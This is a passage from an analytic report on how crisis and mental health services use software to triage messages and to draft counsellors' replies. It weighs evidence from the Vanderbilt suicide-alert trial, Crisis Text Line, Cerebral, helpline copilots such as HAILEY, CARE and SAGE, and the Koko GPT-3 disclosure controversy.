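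The rule also works when some errors are worse than others. If the loss is 100 for a miss, 5 for a false alarm and 1 for a referral, the machine should refer messages with a risk between 1% and 80%. Below 1%, leaving the message alone has a lower expected loss than referring it, and above 80%, flagging it does.

But Chow's rule charges the same price for every referral, whatever the person then does with it. Reviewers make mistakes too, so a better rule counts them:

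Review pays when: cost of review + reviewer's expected error cost < machine's expected error cost

Take the reviewer from the previous section, with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, and a message with a 2% risk.

1. The machine would leave the message alone, because 2% is below the 4.8% threshold. Its expected error cost is 0.02 × 100 = 2.00.
2. The reviewer misses a fifth of true cases, which costs 0.02 × 0.2 × 100 = 0.40.
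3. She also raises a false alarm on a tenth of harmless cases, which costs 0.98 × 0.1 × 5 = 0.49.
4. Her errors cost 0.89 in total, so review pays if it costs less than 2.00 − 0.89 = 1.11.

At 0.1% risk, the expected loss from errors is 0.10 for the machine and 0.52 for the reviewer, so review would make the decision worse even if the reviewer's time were free.

| Risk | Machine's best choice | Machine's error cost | Reviewer's error cost | Most that review is worth |
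|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Leave | 0.10 | 0.52 | Nothing |
| 2% | Leave | 2.00 | 0.89 | 1.11 |
| 4% | Leave | 4.00 | 1.28 | 2.72 |
| 10% | Flag | 4.50 | 2.45 | 2.05 |
| 20% | Flag | 4.00 | 4.40 | Nothing |

Review is most useful near the machine's decision threshold, where the decision is hardest. If each review counts as a loss of 1, review is worthwhile when the risk is between about 1.9% and 14%, a much narrower range than the 1% to 80% that Chow's rule gives. At 20% risk, the reviewer would do more harm by dismissing true cases than good by catching false alarms, so the system should act without waiting for review.

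The rule also explains why reading messages at random is a poor use of staff. Suppose 0.15% of a service's users are in danger, the share OpenAI reported in 2025 as showing signs of suicidal planning or intent. Reviewing a random user would not be worthwhile, however low the cost. A flag from a classifier with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9 would raise the probability that a user is in danger to about 1.3%, and review would then be worthwhile if its cost were below 0.57.

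These results depend heavily on the inputs. At 0.1% risk, nearly all of the loss from the reviewer's errors comes from false alarms, so raising her specificity from 0.9 to 0.99 would change the value of reviewing the message from negative to barely positive (0.03).

The harm from a false alarm matters even more. A harm value of 5 might suit a needless phone call, but *Artificial Intelligence-Based Suicide Prevention* (2019), a law article, lists far worse consequences, including unnecessary confinement and violent confrontations with police. If a false alarm's harm is set at 50, free review is worthwhile for cases with a risk between about 6% and 69%. A service that might send police therefore needs people to check even its high scores.

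### Learning when people do better

Chow's rule assumes that the reviewer is equally accurate on every message. But she may recognise song lyrics easily and be no better than the classifier at judging "I'm done". If the classifier gives both messages a 30% risk, the rule treats them the same way. It would be better to send her the lyric and handle "I'm done" differently, such as by asking the writer what they meant.

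Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed training a system to choose which cases to pass to a person, which they called learning to defer. The training data contain past messages, the reviewers' answers and the right answers. The training penalty counts the system's mistakes on cases it decides and the reviewer's mistakes on cases it defers, plus an amount for the reviewer's time. The system gradually learns to defer the cases where people do better. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) showed that if all mistakes count equally and the reviewer's time adds no penalty, the best rule is to defer whenever the reviewer is more likely than the system to be right.

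This is the best of the four methods in principle, but the hardest to use in a crisis service, because it needs cases where the right answer is known and few services follow up their cases. A service could use senior clinicians' opinions instead, but the system would then learn which reviewers agree with senior clinicians. It would also learn the strengths of particular staff, and might need retraining when they left. A service without good outcome data would probably do better with the simple cost rule and honest estimates.

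### Getting a clinician to look

Choosing the right case helps only if someone acts on it. In *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues (2025) tested two ways of alerting doctors in neurology clinics at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Some neurology patients have conditions linked to suicide, such as Huntington disease, but not every clinic screens for suicide risk.

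At check-in, a model used the patient's diagnoses, medications, past visits and demographic details to estimate the risk of a suicide attempt within 30 days. An estimate of 2% or more triggered an alert. Between August 2022 and February 2023, 596 of 7,732 visits (8%) triggered one. The software randomly assigned each of these visits to either a pop-up that interrupted the clinician or a passive notice in the patient's record.

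| | Pop-up | Passive notice |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 289 | 307 |
| Clinician decided to screen | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) |
| Clinician documented an assessment | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) |

The pop-ups got more attention. But the 42% is the share of visits at which a clinician chose to screen, and clinicians recorded an assessment at only about half of those visits. Vanderbilt University Medical Center's announcement describes the 42% as assessments that doctors conducted, which goes beyond what the trial's data show. Some doctors may have asked the questions without recording the answers.

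The trial had no group without alerts, but in the same clinics a year earlier, clinicians documented an assessment at 8% of visits by patients with similar predicted risk. The pop-ups therefore probably increased screening, although this comparison isn't randomised. The assessment rate with passive notices was lower than the year before, and the notices may have had no effect.

The trial also does not show whether the alerts prevented any harm. It was too small to detect a change in suicide attempts or deaths, and the hospital's records showed no attempts or suicidal thoughts in either group in the 30 days after a visit. The model had given these patients an average risk of about 3.4%, which, if accurate, implies about 19 attempts among the 561 patients. Hospital records miss some attempts, but a gap this large suggests that the model greatly overestimated risk in these clinics.

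Walsh, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *Prospective Validation of an Electronic Health Record–Based, Real-Time Suicide Risk Model*, had already found that the model's performance varied between clinical settings and that it needed recalibrating before use in new ones. Calibration also matters for the cost rule, because a review that seems worthwhile at a predicted risk of 2% is a waste of time if the actual risk is 0.2%.

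Pop-ups can also cause alert fatigue, in which clinicians see so many warnings that they start dismissing them automatically. Walsh and colleagues discuss this risk but didn't measure it. The trial's 71 clinicians saw an average of only about four pop-ups each in six months, too few to show what would happen if every clinic used them every day.

### Triage in working services

Crisis Text Line, an American charity whose volunteers counsel people by text, has ranked its queue since it opened in 2013. The charity's *Embracing AI to Save Lives* (2017) describes the original method, which moved texters to the top if their opening messages contained any of 50 words, such as "die" or "suicide". The software therefore flagged people who wrote that they weren't suicidal, and people grieving for a friend who had died by suicide.

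In 2017 the charity replaced the list with a model trained to recognise words and phrases typical of conversations that counsellors had afterwards classified as high-risk. On more than 45,000 new conversations, the model produced 52% fewer false alarms than the list and had a 13% lower miss rate.

The charity also gave the new model's accuracy as 90.2%. According to Crisis Text Line's *A Decade of Impact Report* (2023), about 20% of conversations involve suicidal thoughts but only 3% involve imminent risk, meaning suicidal thoughts, a plan, the means and a timeframe. If the test conversations had a similar mix, software that never flagged anyone would have been 97% accurate, which is higher than the new model's score.

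Deep neural networks soon replaced that model. Crisis Text Line's *Detecting Crisis*, an undated post from after December 2017, reports that the networks identified 86% of people at severe imminent risk in their first conversations. The charity expected to reach 94% of high-risk texters in under five minutes. Swaminathan and colleagues cite a fall in the median wait for high-risk texters from eight minutes to three, and in the 75th-percentile wait from 35 minutes to 11.

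The post reports 86% sensitivity but no specificity. If specificity were 90%, about one in five of the texters whom the software moved up would be at imminent risk. That rate would be far too low for sending ambulances, but it is acceptable for ordering a queue, because a false alarm only means that somebody who asked for a counsellor gets one sooner. The main harm is to the 14% of at-risk texters whom the software misses, who wait behind those it moved up.

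Those results are about eight years old. Crisis Text Line's *Privacy Policy* (2026) still allows automated processes to set the order in which texters reach a counsellor, but doesn't describe the current model or its accuracy.

Facebook had a different problem because most people whose posts it scanned hadn't asked for help. Its *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time* (2017) announced software that looked for suicidal thoughts in posts and live videos and helped speed up the handling of the most concerning user reports. In one month, the software's detections led to more than 100 wellness checks, in which first responders visit someone to see whether they are safe. We can't tell from that number how many visits were necessary or how many people the software missed.

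Facebook's system used one classifier to score the text of a post and another to score the comments, where friends might be asking if the writer was all right. Engineers fed both scores, along with details such as the time of day and whether the post was on the person's own page, into a random forest, a method that averages many decision trees. Trained reviewers then decided what to do.

Facebook (2018) reports that its classifiers at first raised too many false alarms over everyday exaggeration. The classifiers learned by comparing posts with cases that reviewers had already confirmed. This gave them realistic examples, but it also made the training data unlikely to include kinds of messages that nobody had ever reported or flagged.

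Cerebral's system, which ran in October 2022, has the most detailed published results of the three. A filter first selected messages containing any of 275 words and phrases, and a statistical model then scored them. Every ten minutes, the software posted likely crises to a Slack channel for specialists to read. Messages it didn't post still went through the normal human workflow.

Patients sent 102,471 messages that month, and about one in 200 was a crisis. The system cut the specialists' reading to around 780 messages, or 25 a day, and 66% of the messages they read were real crises. Swaminathan and colleagues report that the system found about 97% of crises, but they describe four crises that the filter blocked, while their data table lists 28. If 28 is right, the system found about 93%. They also relied on staff to notice and report missed crises, so there may have been others.

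The task was easier than these results suggest, because most messages were about routine matters such as appointments. On an earlier set of messages, many of them from patients who had a crisis within the following week, the system's specificity was only 12%. It distinguished crisis messages from routine ones far better than from messages sent shortly before a crisis.

Cerebral's median wait for a specialist was 8 to 13 minutes, depending on the day, down from an average of over nine hours before the system. A few very long waits can inflate an average, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. There was also no control group, but the improvement is too large for these limitations to explain all of it. The specialists usually responded within a minute of a post, so most of the remaining delay came from the software.

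Researchers now build triage tools on large language models, which process a whole message in context instead of adding up weights for words and phrases. The older figures are therefore a poor guide to what a new system could detect, but they are still useful evidence that ranking can shorten waits.

### Who gets left at the bottom

The four crisis messages that Cerebral's filter blocked contained phrases such as "tired of being alive" and "not exist", which weren't on its list. Staff can add phrases after each miss, but people will always find new ways to express despair, and broad phrases also bring in more harmless messages. A language model depends much less on exact wording, though in the tests described earlier, even recent models handled ambiguous risk less well than explicit statements.

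*Speech-based Psychological Crisis Assessment using LLMs* (2026) criticises earlier work that classified hotline calls from transcripts alone, because this discards how callers sound. "I'm fine" can mean very different things depending on the caller's voice, but the transcript is the same. The paper's own system uses recorded speech to sort calls into three levels of crisis.

Risk can also emerge after a system has assigned a rank. Crisis Text Line's neural networks read only a texter's opening messages, so someone who first wrote about an argument at school and mentioned suicide twenty minutes later would have started with a low score. A counsellor would normally be there by then to notice the change, but a chatbot conversation may have no person following it.

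Scoring a conversation again after every message gives the classifier more chances to be wrong. With a 1% false-alarm rate per message and independent errors, 18% of harmless conversations would trigger an alarm within 20 messages. Errors in the same conversation are usually correlated, so the real figure would be lower, but a service still needs to set its threshold based on the false-alarm rate for whole conversations.

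People may also be placed too low in the queue if the model handles their language badly. Ma, El Hachem and colleagues (2026) studied Lebanon's national suicide prevention line, where callers speak Levantine Arabic, in *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls*. They counted a call as high-risk if the operator recorded that the caller was thinking about a method, had some intent to act or had a specific plan.

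The test set contained 60 calls, 18 of them high-risk. A language model specialising in Arabic found none of the 18 without further training, and 12 after training on other calls from the same helpline. A general-purpose model trained on English machine translations of the calls found 16.

A difference of only four calls doesn't prove that translation is better, and the two models differed in more than language. The researchers also dropped 29 of 438 transcripts because the translation was incomplete or garbled, which a working helpline couldn't do with a caller. The improvement from 0 to 12 is more important. If a service had installed the Arabic model without training it on local calls, its triage system would have detected nobody at high risk, and the service might not have noticed if it never checked the unflagged calls.

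When callers in several languages share one queue, the service should measure sensitivity separately for each language. Overall sensitivity can be high even when it is very low for a small language group, and callers in that group would wait longer because everyone else's scores were more accurate.

### When a reply could change the outcome

All these methods rank people mainly by how much danger they seem to be in. Another approach is to look for cases where a person's attention would make the most difference. In *Hanging in the Balance*, Nguyen, Lee and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2025) tried to detect "pivotal moments" in Crisis Text Line conversations, when the counsellor's next reply could greatly affect the outcome. The outcome they predicted was whether the texter would abandon the conversation.

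Each time a texter sends a message, a language model writes ten replies that a counsellor might plausibly give. A second model forecasts the chance that the texter will leave after each one. The score for that moment is the variance of the ten forecasts:

Pivotal score = variance of P(texter leaves | conversation so far + possible reply)

Suppose the forecast risk of the texter leaving is 50% after every reply. The texter may well leave, but the choice of reply seems to make no difference, so the score is 0. If the forecast is 20% after five of the replies and 80% after the other five, the average is still 50%, but the score is 0.09. These two moments would rank equally by risk of leaving. A supervisor with time to help in only one conversation should choose the second.

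Nguyen and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 past conversations. Half ended with the texter leaving, and half with the texter rating the counsellor as helpful. Counsellors took an average of 102 seconds to reply at the most pivotal moments and 94.5 seconds at the least pivotal, although the slower replies were not longer. One of the researchers also read 20 pairs of moments, each with one high-scoring and one low-scoring moment, and judged the high-scoring moment more pivotal in 16 pairs.

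This evidence is modest. The forecasting model was right 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Counsellors took 7.5 seconds longer at pivotal moments, which suggests that they found these moments harder, but the difficulty might have had some other cause than the moments being pivotal. Replies at these moments tended to improve the predicted outcome in conversations that ended well and worsen it in those that didn't, but Nguyen and colleagues don't claim that the replies caused the outcomes.

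A supervisor might still find the pivotal score useful. Crisis Text Line's counsellors ask about suicidal thoughts, plans, means and timing, in that order, and involve a supervisor if the risk is high. *Text Psychometrics*, which also uses the charity's data, suggests that a model could alert the supervisor earlier. A pivotal score could also alert them to conversations in which the texter is in less danger but the counsellor needs help, such as when someone writes "I don't know what to do right now."

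This method shouldn't replace the risk ranking, however. One low-scoring message came from a texter who had been "planning to do this for at least a week". It scored low because the choice of reply made little difference to how likely the texter was to leave, which has no bearing on how urgently that person needed help.

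## How do people work with retrieved material and drafted replies?

Once a case reaches a counsellor, software can also help her write the reply. Suppose she is handling two other chats when a client writes, "My grandfather died last week. We were so close, and I never got to say goodbye." At least five kinds of tool could help, and they differ in how much of the work they leave to her. The wording in the table is invented.

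| Pattern | What the software supplies | What the counsellor still does |
|---|---|---|
| Stock reply | A line that a person wrote in advance, such as "I'm so sorry for your loss" | Chooses the line and adds something personal |
| Reference passages | Extracts from past chats with other bereaved people | Decides what is relevant and writes the whole reply |
| Ranked candidates | Three short replies, such as a sympathetic remark, a summary of what the client said and an open question | Picks one, edits it or ignores them all |
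| Complete draft | A whole reply with sympathy, reassurance and a question | Sends, edits or discards it |
| Comments on her own draft | A suggestion to replace her "Don't worry, he knew you loved him" with a line about how much it must hurt | Writes first, then decides what to change |

A complete draft also shows her the software's reply before she has thought of her own, whereas comments on a draft she wrote come after she has considered the client.

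### Stock replies and past chats

Vice's *Startup Uses AI Chatbot to Provide Mental Health Counseling* (2023) describes a simple stock-reply system at Koko, a free service whose users support one another online. Koko asked a reporter to comfort someone who had trouble loving themselves. The reporter could open with "You're NOT a loser", "I've been there", "Sorry to hear this :(" or "Other", and then had to add a few sentences. A service can check lines like these once, before anyone uses them. But they can still be untrue. For example, a helper who tells a grieving person "I've been there" may never have lost anyone.

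The Dutch national helpline, 113 Suicide Prevention, tried a tool that gave counsellors with writer's block reference passages from similar moments in old chats. Salmi, Mérelle and colleagues (2021) designed the tool and described it in *Content-Based Recommender Support System for Counselors in a Suicide Prevention Chat Helpline*. According to *From Words to Actions*, which describes the wider project, the tool's suggestions beat random ones in a simulation but were less useful than tailored advice from a human expert.

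In *Real-time assistance in suicide prevention helplines using a deep learning-based recommender system*, Salmi, Mérelle and colleagues then tested an improved version in live chats. It searched 3,816 chats that clients had rated positively and displayed the five closest matches. Each match appeared with the three messages before it, so the counsellor could see whether the situations were alike. The designers disabled copy and paste to encourage counsellors to use their own words.

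The trial randomly assigned 48 counsellors to work with or without the tool. Those with it rated their ability to handle difficult situations at 7.5 out of 10, and those without it at 7.9, which was not a significant difference. The researchers had wanted 74 participants, so the trial could easily have missed a small effect.

In the usage records, only 64 of the 180 requests that the researchers could classify came when a suggestion could still have helped with the reply. The tool found something usable in 53 of those cases. Counsellors adopted a suggestion in 15 of the 53, used parts of one in 21 and wrote something different in 17. They therefore still reused somebody else's reply, even though copy and paste was disabled and they had to type the text.

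In many of the other cases, the counsellor had answered before consulting the tool. Salmi and colleagues suggest that counsellors didn't trust it or weren't used to it. Some may also have wanted to compare their answer with a colleague's, which could be a good way to learn, but the trial didn't test this.

Retrieval worked best for short, common messages. The grieving client's message is a good candidate for retrieval. A long account of a family quarrel at the funeral would be harder to match, and the counsellor would probably want more help with it.

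### Three replies to choose from

*Helping the Helper* (Hsu, Shah and colleagues, 2025) presents CARE, a tool for volunteers on 7 Cups, a large peer support platform. CARE estimates which of eight counselling techniques suits the moment and writes a reply for each of the three most likely to fit. A filter removes replies that are abusive or ask for unnecessary personal details. The volunteer sees the remaining replies in order of estimated fit, with the name of the technique above each. Clicking on a reply puts it in the text box, where the volunteer can edit it.

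A volunteer replying to the grieving client might see one suggestion labelled "Reflection", which restates what the client means and feels, and another labelled "Open question". The labels give her a reason for each suggestion, which an unlabelled draft doesn't. But CARE was weak at reflections, and an automatic check recognised only 64% of its intended reflections as reflections. It used small language models that are now badly out of date, so a new version would probably do better.

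Hsu and colleagues designed CARE as a practice tool. In the evaluation, fifteen volunteers each held two chats with a researcher who played the client, using the tool in only one of them. The researchers concluded that it especially helped beginners in difficult situations. That is encouraging, but a study of fifteen people can't show whether beginners would become better counsellors.

### A complete draft on a crisis line

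The fullest evidence on complete drafts comes from Pham and colleagues' study of the WhatsApp helpline in India. Since March 2025, counsellors there have been able to ask a copilot for a draft at any point in a chat, and the draft appears in a separate panel. More than 200 counsellors have had access to the copilot, which has supported over a million of their messages.

One example in the paper closely resembles our case. The copilot's draft acknowledges the pain of not having said goodbye to a grandfather, says the feeling is natural and may take time to process, and asks whether there is a friend or relative the client could talk to. The counsellor kept the whole draft and added, "It must be so hurtful."

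The researchers collected 94,209 messages that 108 counsellors sent while using the copilot between 8 March and 8 October 2025. They analysed the edits in 27,778 of them and excluded the other 66,431 (70.5%). The excluded messages include both those where counsellors barely changed the draft and those where they rejected it. The researchers don't report how many there were of each, so the share of messages that counsellors sent nearly unchanged is unknown. It would be 56% of the total if a fifth of the excluded messages were rejections, and 35% if half were.

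The test for "barely changed" can miss important edits. The researchers compared each draft with the final message using BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 for how many words and short runs of words two texts share, and excluded pairs that scored above 0.9. In the 52-word draft about the grandfather, changing "grandfather" to "grandmother" would leave a score of about 0.95 on the usual formula, so a counsellor who corrected who had died would count as having made no substantial edit. Adding "It must be so hurtful" lowers the score to about 0.88, which counts as a substantial edit.

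A language model sorted the substantial edits into categories, and one message could belong to several.

| Edit | Share of edited messages | Share of all 94,209 messages |
|---|---|---|
| Removed a question | 55.0% | 15.8% |
| Removed an empathy statement | 33.5% | 9.6% |
| Changed a question | 25.7% | 7.4% |
| Made the message more specific | 16.5% | 4.7% |
| Added an empathy statement | 7.5% | 2.1% |

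Counsellors removed empathy more than four times as often as they added it. Yet in the survey's open-ended answers, they mentioned the copilot's empathetic wording more than any other benefit. The most likely explanation is that they valued the reminder to be empathetic but got too much of it. A sentence about how painful something must be can help once but sound hollow the fifth time. Repetition was also their most common complaint.

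Removing a question is harder to interpret. Some counsellors removed early questions to build trust and let the client lead, which seems right for someone who has just mentioned a death. But counsellors also need questions to find out whether a client is in danger. The analysis doesn't distinguish questions about hobbies from questions about suicidal thoughts, so we can't tell whether the edits made the chats safer.

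### What counsellors thought of it

In April and May 2025, the researchers surveyed counsellors who had used the copilot for at least a month, and 56 of 69 replied. Almost all (98.2%) found it helpful, and 89.3% were likely to keep using it. Most said it helped them structure their sentences (83.9%), made them more efficient (80.4%) and reduced their stress (78.6%). These results probably overstate the copilot's benefits somewhat, because the survey left out people who had never used it and the helpline's leaders, who encouraged its use, were involved in recruiting participants.

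The copilot was also useful as a second reader. In interviews, 14 of 20 counsellors said it had caught something they had missed. One said it had flagged the absence of a client's husband, which changed her whole view of the case.

Some counsellors thought it moved to solutions too quickly. One complained that it "does not allow enough space for the client to open up". This is a serious fault in a reply about bereavement, where there may be nothing to solve.

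Survey respondents disagreed about how much the copilot helped in dangerous cases. About a fifth named suicide or self-injury as the area where it helped most, and 14.3% named it as the area where it helped least. Six of the seven counsellors with more than three years' experience agreed that the copilot helped keep clients safe, but only nine of the 20 with less than six months' experience agreed. One newcomer said that in high-risk cases she could write a better response than the copilot's while she waited for it.

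Pham and colleagues didn't ask clients for their views or measure their symptoms, satisfaction or whether they stayed in the chat. They mention earlier work at the same helpline in which the copilot improved counselling on 23 measures of quality, but a reply can score well on such measures without helping the client.

### What does light editing show?

If counsellors did send most drafts nearly unchanged, the drafts may have been good. The counsellors may also have stopped reading them closely, as automation bias would predict, and both could easily be true.

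The rate of editing doesn't measure how well people catch flawed drafts. Imagine 1,000 drafts, of which 100 contain a serious flaw. A careful counsellor fixes 90 of the flawed drafts and changes nothing else. A careless one edits 90 drafts at random, so on average she fixes nine flawed drafts and changes 81 good ones. Both edit 9% of the drafts, but the careful counsellor sends 10 flawed replies and the careless one sends an average of 91.

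The Indian data include nearly 28,000 substantial edits, which are hard to explain unless some counsellors were reading the drafts. But a few heavy users could dominate the totals and averages for the 108 people. Among the 28 counsellors whom the researchers interviewed or observed, two had each requested more than 10,000 drafts by March 2026, and seven had requested fewer than 100.

The helpline could learn more from records it may already have. It could first count the rejected drafts separately, then have clinicians rate a sample of the original drafts without knowing what the counsellors did with them. If counsellors were reading carefully, the drafts they edited or rejected should be worse than those they sent untouched. If they are no worse, the edits probably reflect habit or personal style.

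It would also help to time how long counsellors take to send each draft. At 240 words a minute, the draft about the grandfather takes 13 seconds to read, so a counsellor who sends it after three seconds can't have read it properly. A long delay is weaker evidence that she did read it, because she may have been busy with another chat. Another useful check would be whether the same counsellor edits drafts of similar quality less when she has three chats open than when she has one.

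The most direct test is for researchers to plant errors in drafted replies, such as naming the wrong relative or ignoring a hint about suicide, and count how many the counsellors catch. The researchers would use practice chats, because doing this to real clients would be indefensible.

Because even perfect checking wouldn't show whether the copilot helps clients, the helpline could make it available in a random half of chats and compare how many clients stay and how they feel afterwards.

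### Losing skills and sounding like yourself

In the survey, 69.6% of counsellors said the copilot had improved their skills, but 11 of the 20 interviewees worried that it would erode them. These answers are compatible because a counsellor can pick up good phrases from the drafts while getting less practice at finding her own words.

The difference will matter when counsellors have to reply without a draft. One counsellor feared that if she relied on the copilot too much, she wouldn't develop the skills she needed for phone calls. Another refused to use it while she was still learning. Pham and colleagues also cite research linking routine AI assistance to a decline in clinicians' unassisted skill. The worry is plausible, but they didn't test their own counsellors without the copilot. A helpline could do so by having counsellors handle a few practice chats unaided before they start using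 the copilot and again some months later.

Even more people were troubled by authenticity, which came up in 18 of the 20 interviews, though only 10.7% of survey respondents mentioned it unprompted. "They're still not my sentences," one counsellor said. Fourteen interviewees had used the copilot less after clients asked whether they were talking to an AI. Some of the helpline's clients had voiced that suspicion before the copilot existed.

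The researchers doubt that asking people to approve complete drafts is the right design. They suggest offering smaller pieces, such as a safety reminder or a single empathetic sentence, or limiting the copilot to certain stages of a chat. They also suggest letting clients choose to talk to an AI, with a person available if needed, which would give counsellors more time for other clients.

### Comments on the counsellor's own draft

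In *Human-AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2022) tested a tool called HAILEY. A supporter first types a reply and can then ask for help, and HAILEY suggests sentences to add or replacements for existing ones. In the paper's example, it suggests replacing "Don't worry!" with "It must be a real struggle!"

The trial recruited 300 users of TalkLife, an online peer support platform, and randomly gave 139 of them access to HAILEY. All participants received brief empathy training and then replied to ten old posts. Another program scored the empathy in each reply from 0 to 6.

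| Supporters | Without HAILEY | With HAILEY | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.48 | 1.77 | 19.6% |
| Those who found writing replies difficult | 1.25 | 1.74 | 38.9% |
| Those who didn't | 1.60 | 1.79 | 11.9% |

With the tool, supporters who struggled did almost as well as everyone else. But the gains sound larger as percentages than they are, since even the best group averaged less than 2 out of 6. Other TalkLife users, who compared replies directly, had a modest preference for those written with HAILEY. They chose these 46.9% of the time and replies written without it 37.4% of the time, and otherwise saw no difference.

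The result for people who struggled is less reliable because the researchers asked about difficulty only after the task, and using HAILEY may have changed who reported it. Comparing participants by experience avoids this problem, since they reported their experience beforehand. Those new to peer support gained 33.7%, against 12.5% for the rest, so it seems likely that HAILEY helped weaker writers most.

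People who wrote first still borrowed HAILEY's words. Of the participants the researchers could classify, about 65% used suggestions directly, usually by clicking a button, and 18% reworked the ideas in their own words. Only 2.6% consulted HAILEY for every post and always used its suggestions, while 22% never consulted it. Replies from those who never consulted it scored lowest, at 1.13, though these people may have differed from the others in many ways.

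HAILEY's suggestions could also be untrue for the supporter sending them. One participant complained that "the feedback would consistently assume I've been through the same thing". If HAILEY suggested "I know how it feels to lose a grandparent" to a supporter whose grandparents were all alive, accepting it would mean lying to the client.

About 70% of participants felt more confident after using the tool, but Sharma and colleagues didn't test whether they then wrote better replies without it. The study also excluded posts about suicide and self-harm, and the people who had written the posts never received the replies. The Indian study involved real clients but had no randomised comparison like HAILEY's, and nobody has compared the two designs directly.

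My reading of this evidence would be too confident if it declared a winner, but the designs seem to suit different people.

A beginner probably benefits more from writing her own reply before seeing a draft, because she needs the practice. An experienced counsellor with three chats open may benefit more from a complete draft, because she can judge it quickly and has less time to write.

### Learning from chats that went well

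Newer systems try to make drafts sound more like a good counsellor. *CARE* (Astrin, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes one for Sahar, an Israeli suicide prevention chat line in Hebrew and Arabic. The system is unrelated to the 7 Cups tool of the same name. The team took 1,000 chats in each language that Sahar's counsellors had rated 4 or 5 out of 5 for effectiveness, trained an open language model on 800 of them and kept 200 for testing.

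At each point in the test chats, CARE read the conversation so far and wrote the next reply, and the team compared it with the counsellor's reply. Both replies used the same technique, such as reflecting a feeling or making a suggestion, 53% of the time in Hebrew and 74% in Arabic. Three open models without the special training did worse. Privacy rules kept the chats on local machines, so the team couldn't compare CARE with the leading commercial models.

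Similarity to one counsellor's reply is a weak test of quality. Several quite different replies to the grieving client could be equally good, and a model that copied a counsellor's mistake would score well. Astrin and colleagues acknowledge that automated scores can't replace expert judgement, and they haven't tested CARE in live chats.

Aharon, Ben Dayan and colleagues (2026) trained their system, *SAGE*, on real crisis chats in which a psychologist had labelled the technique behind each counsellor's message. SAGE first predicts which technique to use next and then writes a reply that uses it. In a blind comparison of 307 pairs of replies, a psychologist preferred SAGE's reply in 50.2% of cases and a simpler trained model's in 34.5%, with the rest tied.

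One example shows why the choice of technique matters. A client wrote that they had no strength left and sometimes wanted to end it. The simpler model expressed sympathy and worry, while SAGE also asked whether the client intended to die that night. The comparison relied on one psychologist and didn't include the human counsellors' own replies. It also used recorded chats, so nobody knows how the clients would have responded to either model.

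Training only on successful chats creates another problem, because a chat can go well when the counsellor is skilful or when the client is easier to help. The Dutch tool and the 7 Cups version of CARE both relied on clients' ratings, which miss people who leave in anger or despair without leaving a rating. Sahar's counsellors rate their own chats, but they can't know what happened to the client the next day. Software trained only on successful chats may therefore be least prepared for the clients who most need a good reply. Adding difficult chats, with an expert's account of what the counsellor should have said, would be slower but probably safer.

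### Koko and the duty to tell people

In October 2022, Koko let its helpers ask GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, for a complete draft that they could edit, send or reject. NowThis' *When AI Meets Mental Health* (2023) reports that the test involved about 30,000 messages and 4,000 users. On 6 January 2023, Koko's co-founder, Rob Morris, wrote on Twitter that people had rated the AI-assisted messages significantly higher than messages that helpers wrote alone, and that response times had halved to well under a minute. But he added that "once people learned" that a machine had helped write the messages, "it didn't work".

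Many readers took this to mean that Koko had deceived people in distress and told them afterwards. Morris said they had misunderstood. He told Gizmodo, in *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users*, that "people" meant himself and his team, that Koko had explained the bot when users signed up, and that each message carried a note saying it was "written in collaboration with Koko Bot". New Scientist updated *Mental health service criticised for experiment with AI chatbot* (2023) to include his account. But Koko's page on the chat platform Discord promised to connect users with "real people who truly get you".

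Even if every message carried the note, the dispute over consent would remain, because knowing that software helped write a message is different from agreeing to take part in an experiment. Morris told Vice that the test would be exempt from the usual research rules because it added no risk and Koko collected no identifying information. No ethics board reviewed it. The psychiatrist John Torous told Gizmodo that anyone using technology outside the standard of care should "overly disclose" what they are doing. *Hidden Use of ChatGPT in Online Mental Health Counseling Raises Ethical Concerns* quotes the ethicist Art Caplan, who thought the test was likely to set back the use of AI in mental health.

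The linguist Emily Bender asked whether Koko was leaving its helpers accountable for the AI's harmful suggestions because they had chosen to use it. That would put unpaid volunteers in the position Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

The episode is weak evidence about copilots. Helpers decided when to use the bot, so ratings with and without it aren't directly comparable, and Koko stopped the test after a few days. Morris said the messages felt "kind of sterile" and that he could begin to spot the ones helpers had hardly edited.

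The case for telling clients about the software is strongest when it writes the whole reply. Getting its advice on a counsellor's own draft is more like asking a colleague, and few clients would feel deceived to learn of it. But a client who asks "Are you a real person?" and hears "Yes" could reasonably feel misled if the counsellor has been sending the software's drafts unedited, even though the answer is true. Pham and colleagues don't report what the Indian helpline told clients about its copilot.

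A note on every message, like Koko's, is honest but not very informative, because it looks the same whether the helper rewrote the draft or never read it. It may also make replies less comforting, since people tend to feel less supported by words they attribute to an AI. A crisis service could instead say at the start of a chat that counsellors sometimes use AI to help with wording and that a person reads and approves every message. That last claim has to be true, which is another reason to measure how closely counsellors read the drafts. The service could also let clients ask for a counsellor who writes unaided. Where the copilot drafts only on request, as in India, the counsellor can write unaided by not requesting drafts.

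## When should the affected person be the one who decides?

Letting clients ask for a counsellor who writes without automated help gives them part of the decision. Services can often give the affected person more control over decisions about photographs, advertising and identity, because that person usually has information the system lacks and is well enough to share it. It is hard to learn what they want without hiding the choice in a settings menu or hurting them by asking.

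### Year in Review

Eric Meyer, an American web designer, lost his daughter Rebecca on her sixth birthday, in June 2014, according to MPR News' *Facebook finds not everyone likes 'Year in Review' app* (2014). That December, Facebook was inviting people to share a Year in Review, an album that its software put together from their posts. Meyer avoided making one, but on Christmas Eve an advertisement for the feature appeared in his feed, with Rebecca's face on a cheerful background and the words "Eric, here's what your year looked like!" Meyer's *Inadvertent Algorithmic Cruelty* (2014) describes how the advertisement kept coming back with new backgrounds, and how he could see no obvious way to stop it.

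Shalby (2014), in *Facebook's inability to be 'human' results in messy 'Year in Review'*, explains that the software chose posts by how many people had responded to them. For most users this worked well, because their most popular posts showed weddings, holidays and new babies. But many friends also respond to news of a death. Facebook had only a Like button until 2016, so people pressed the same button to send sympathy as to send congratulations.

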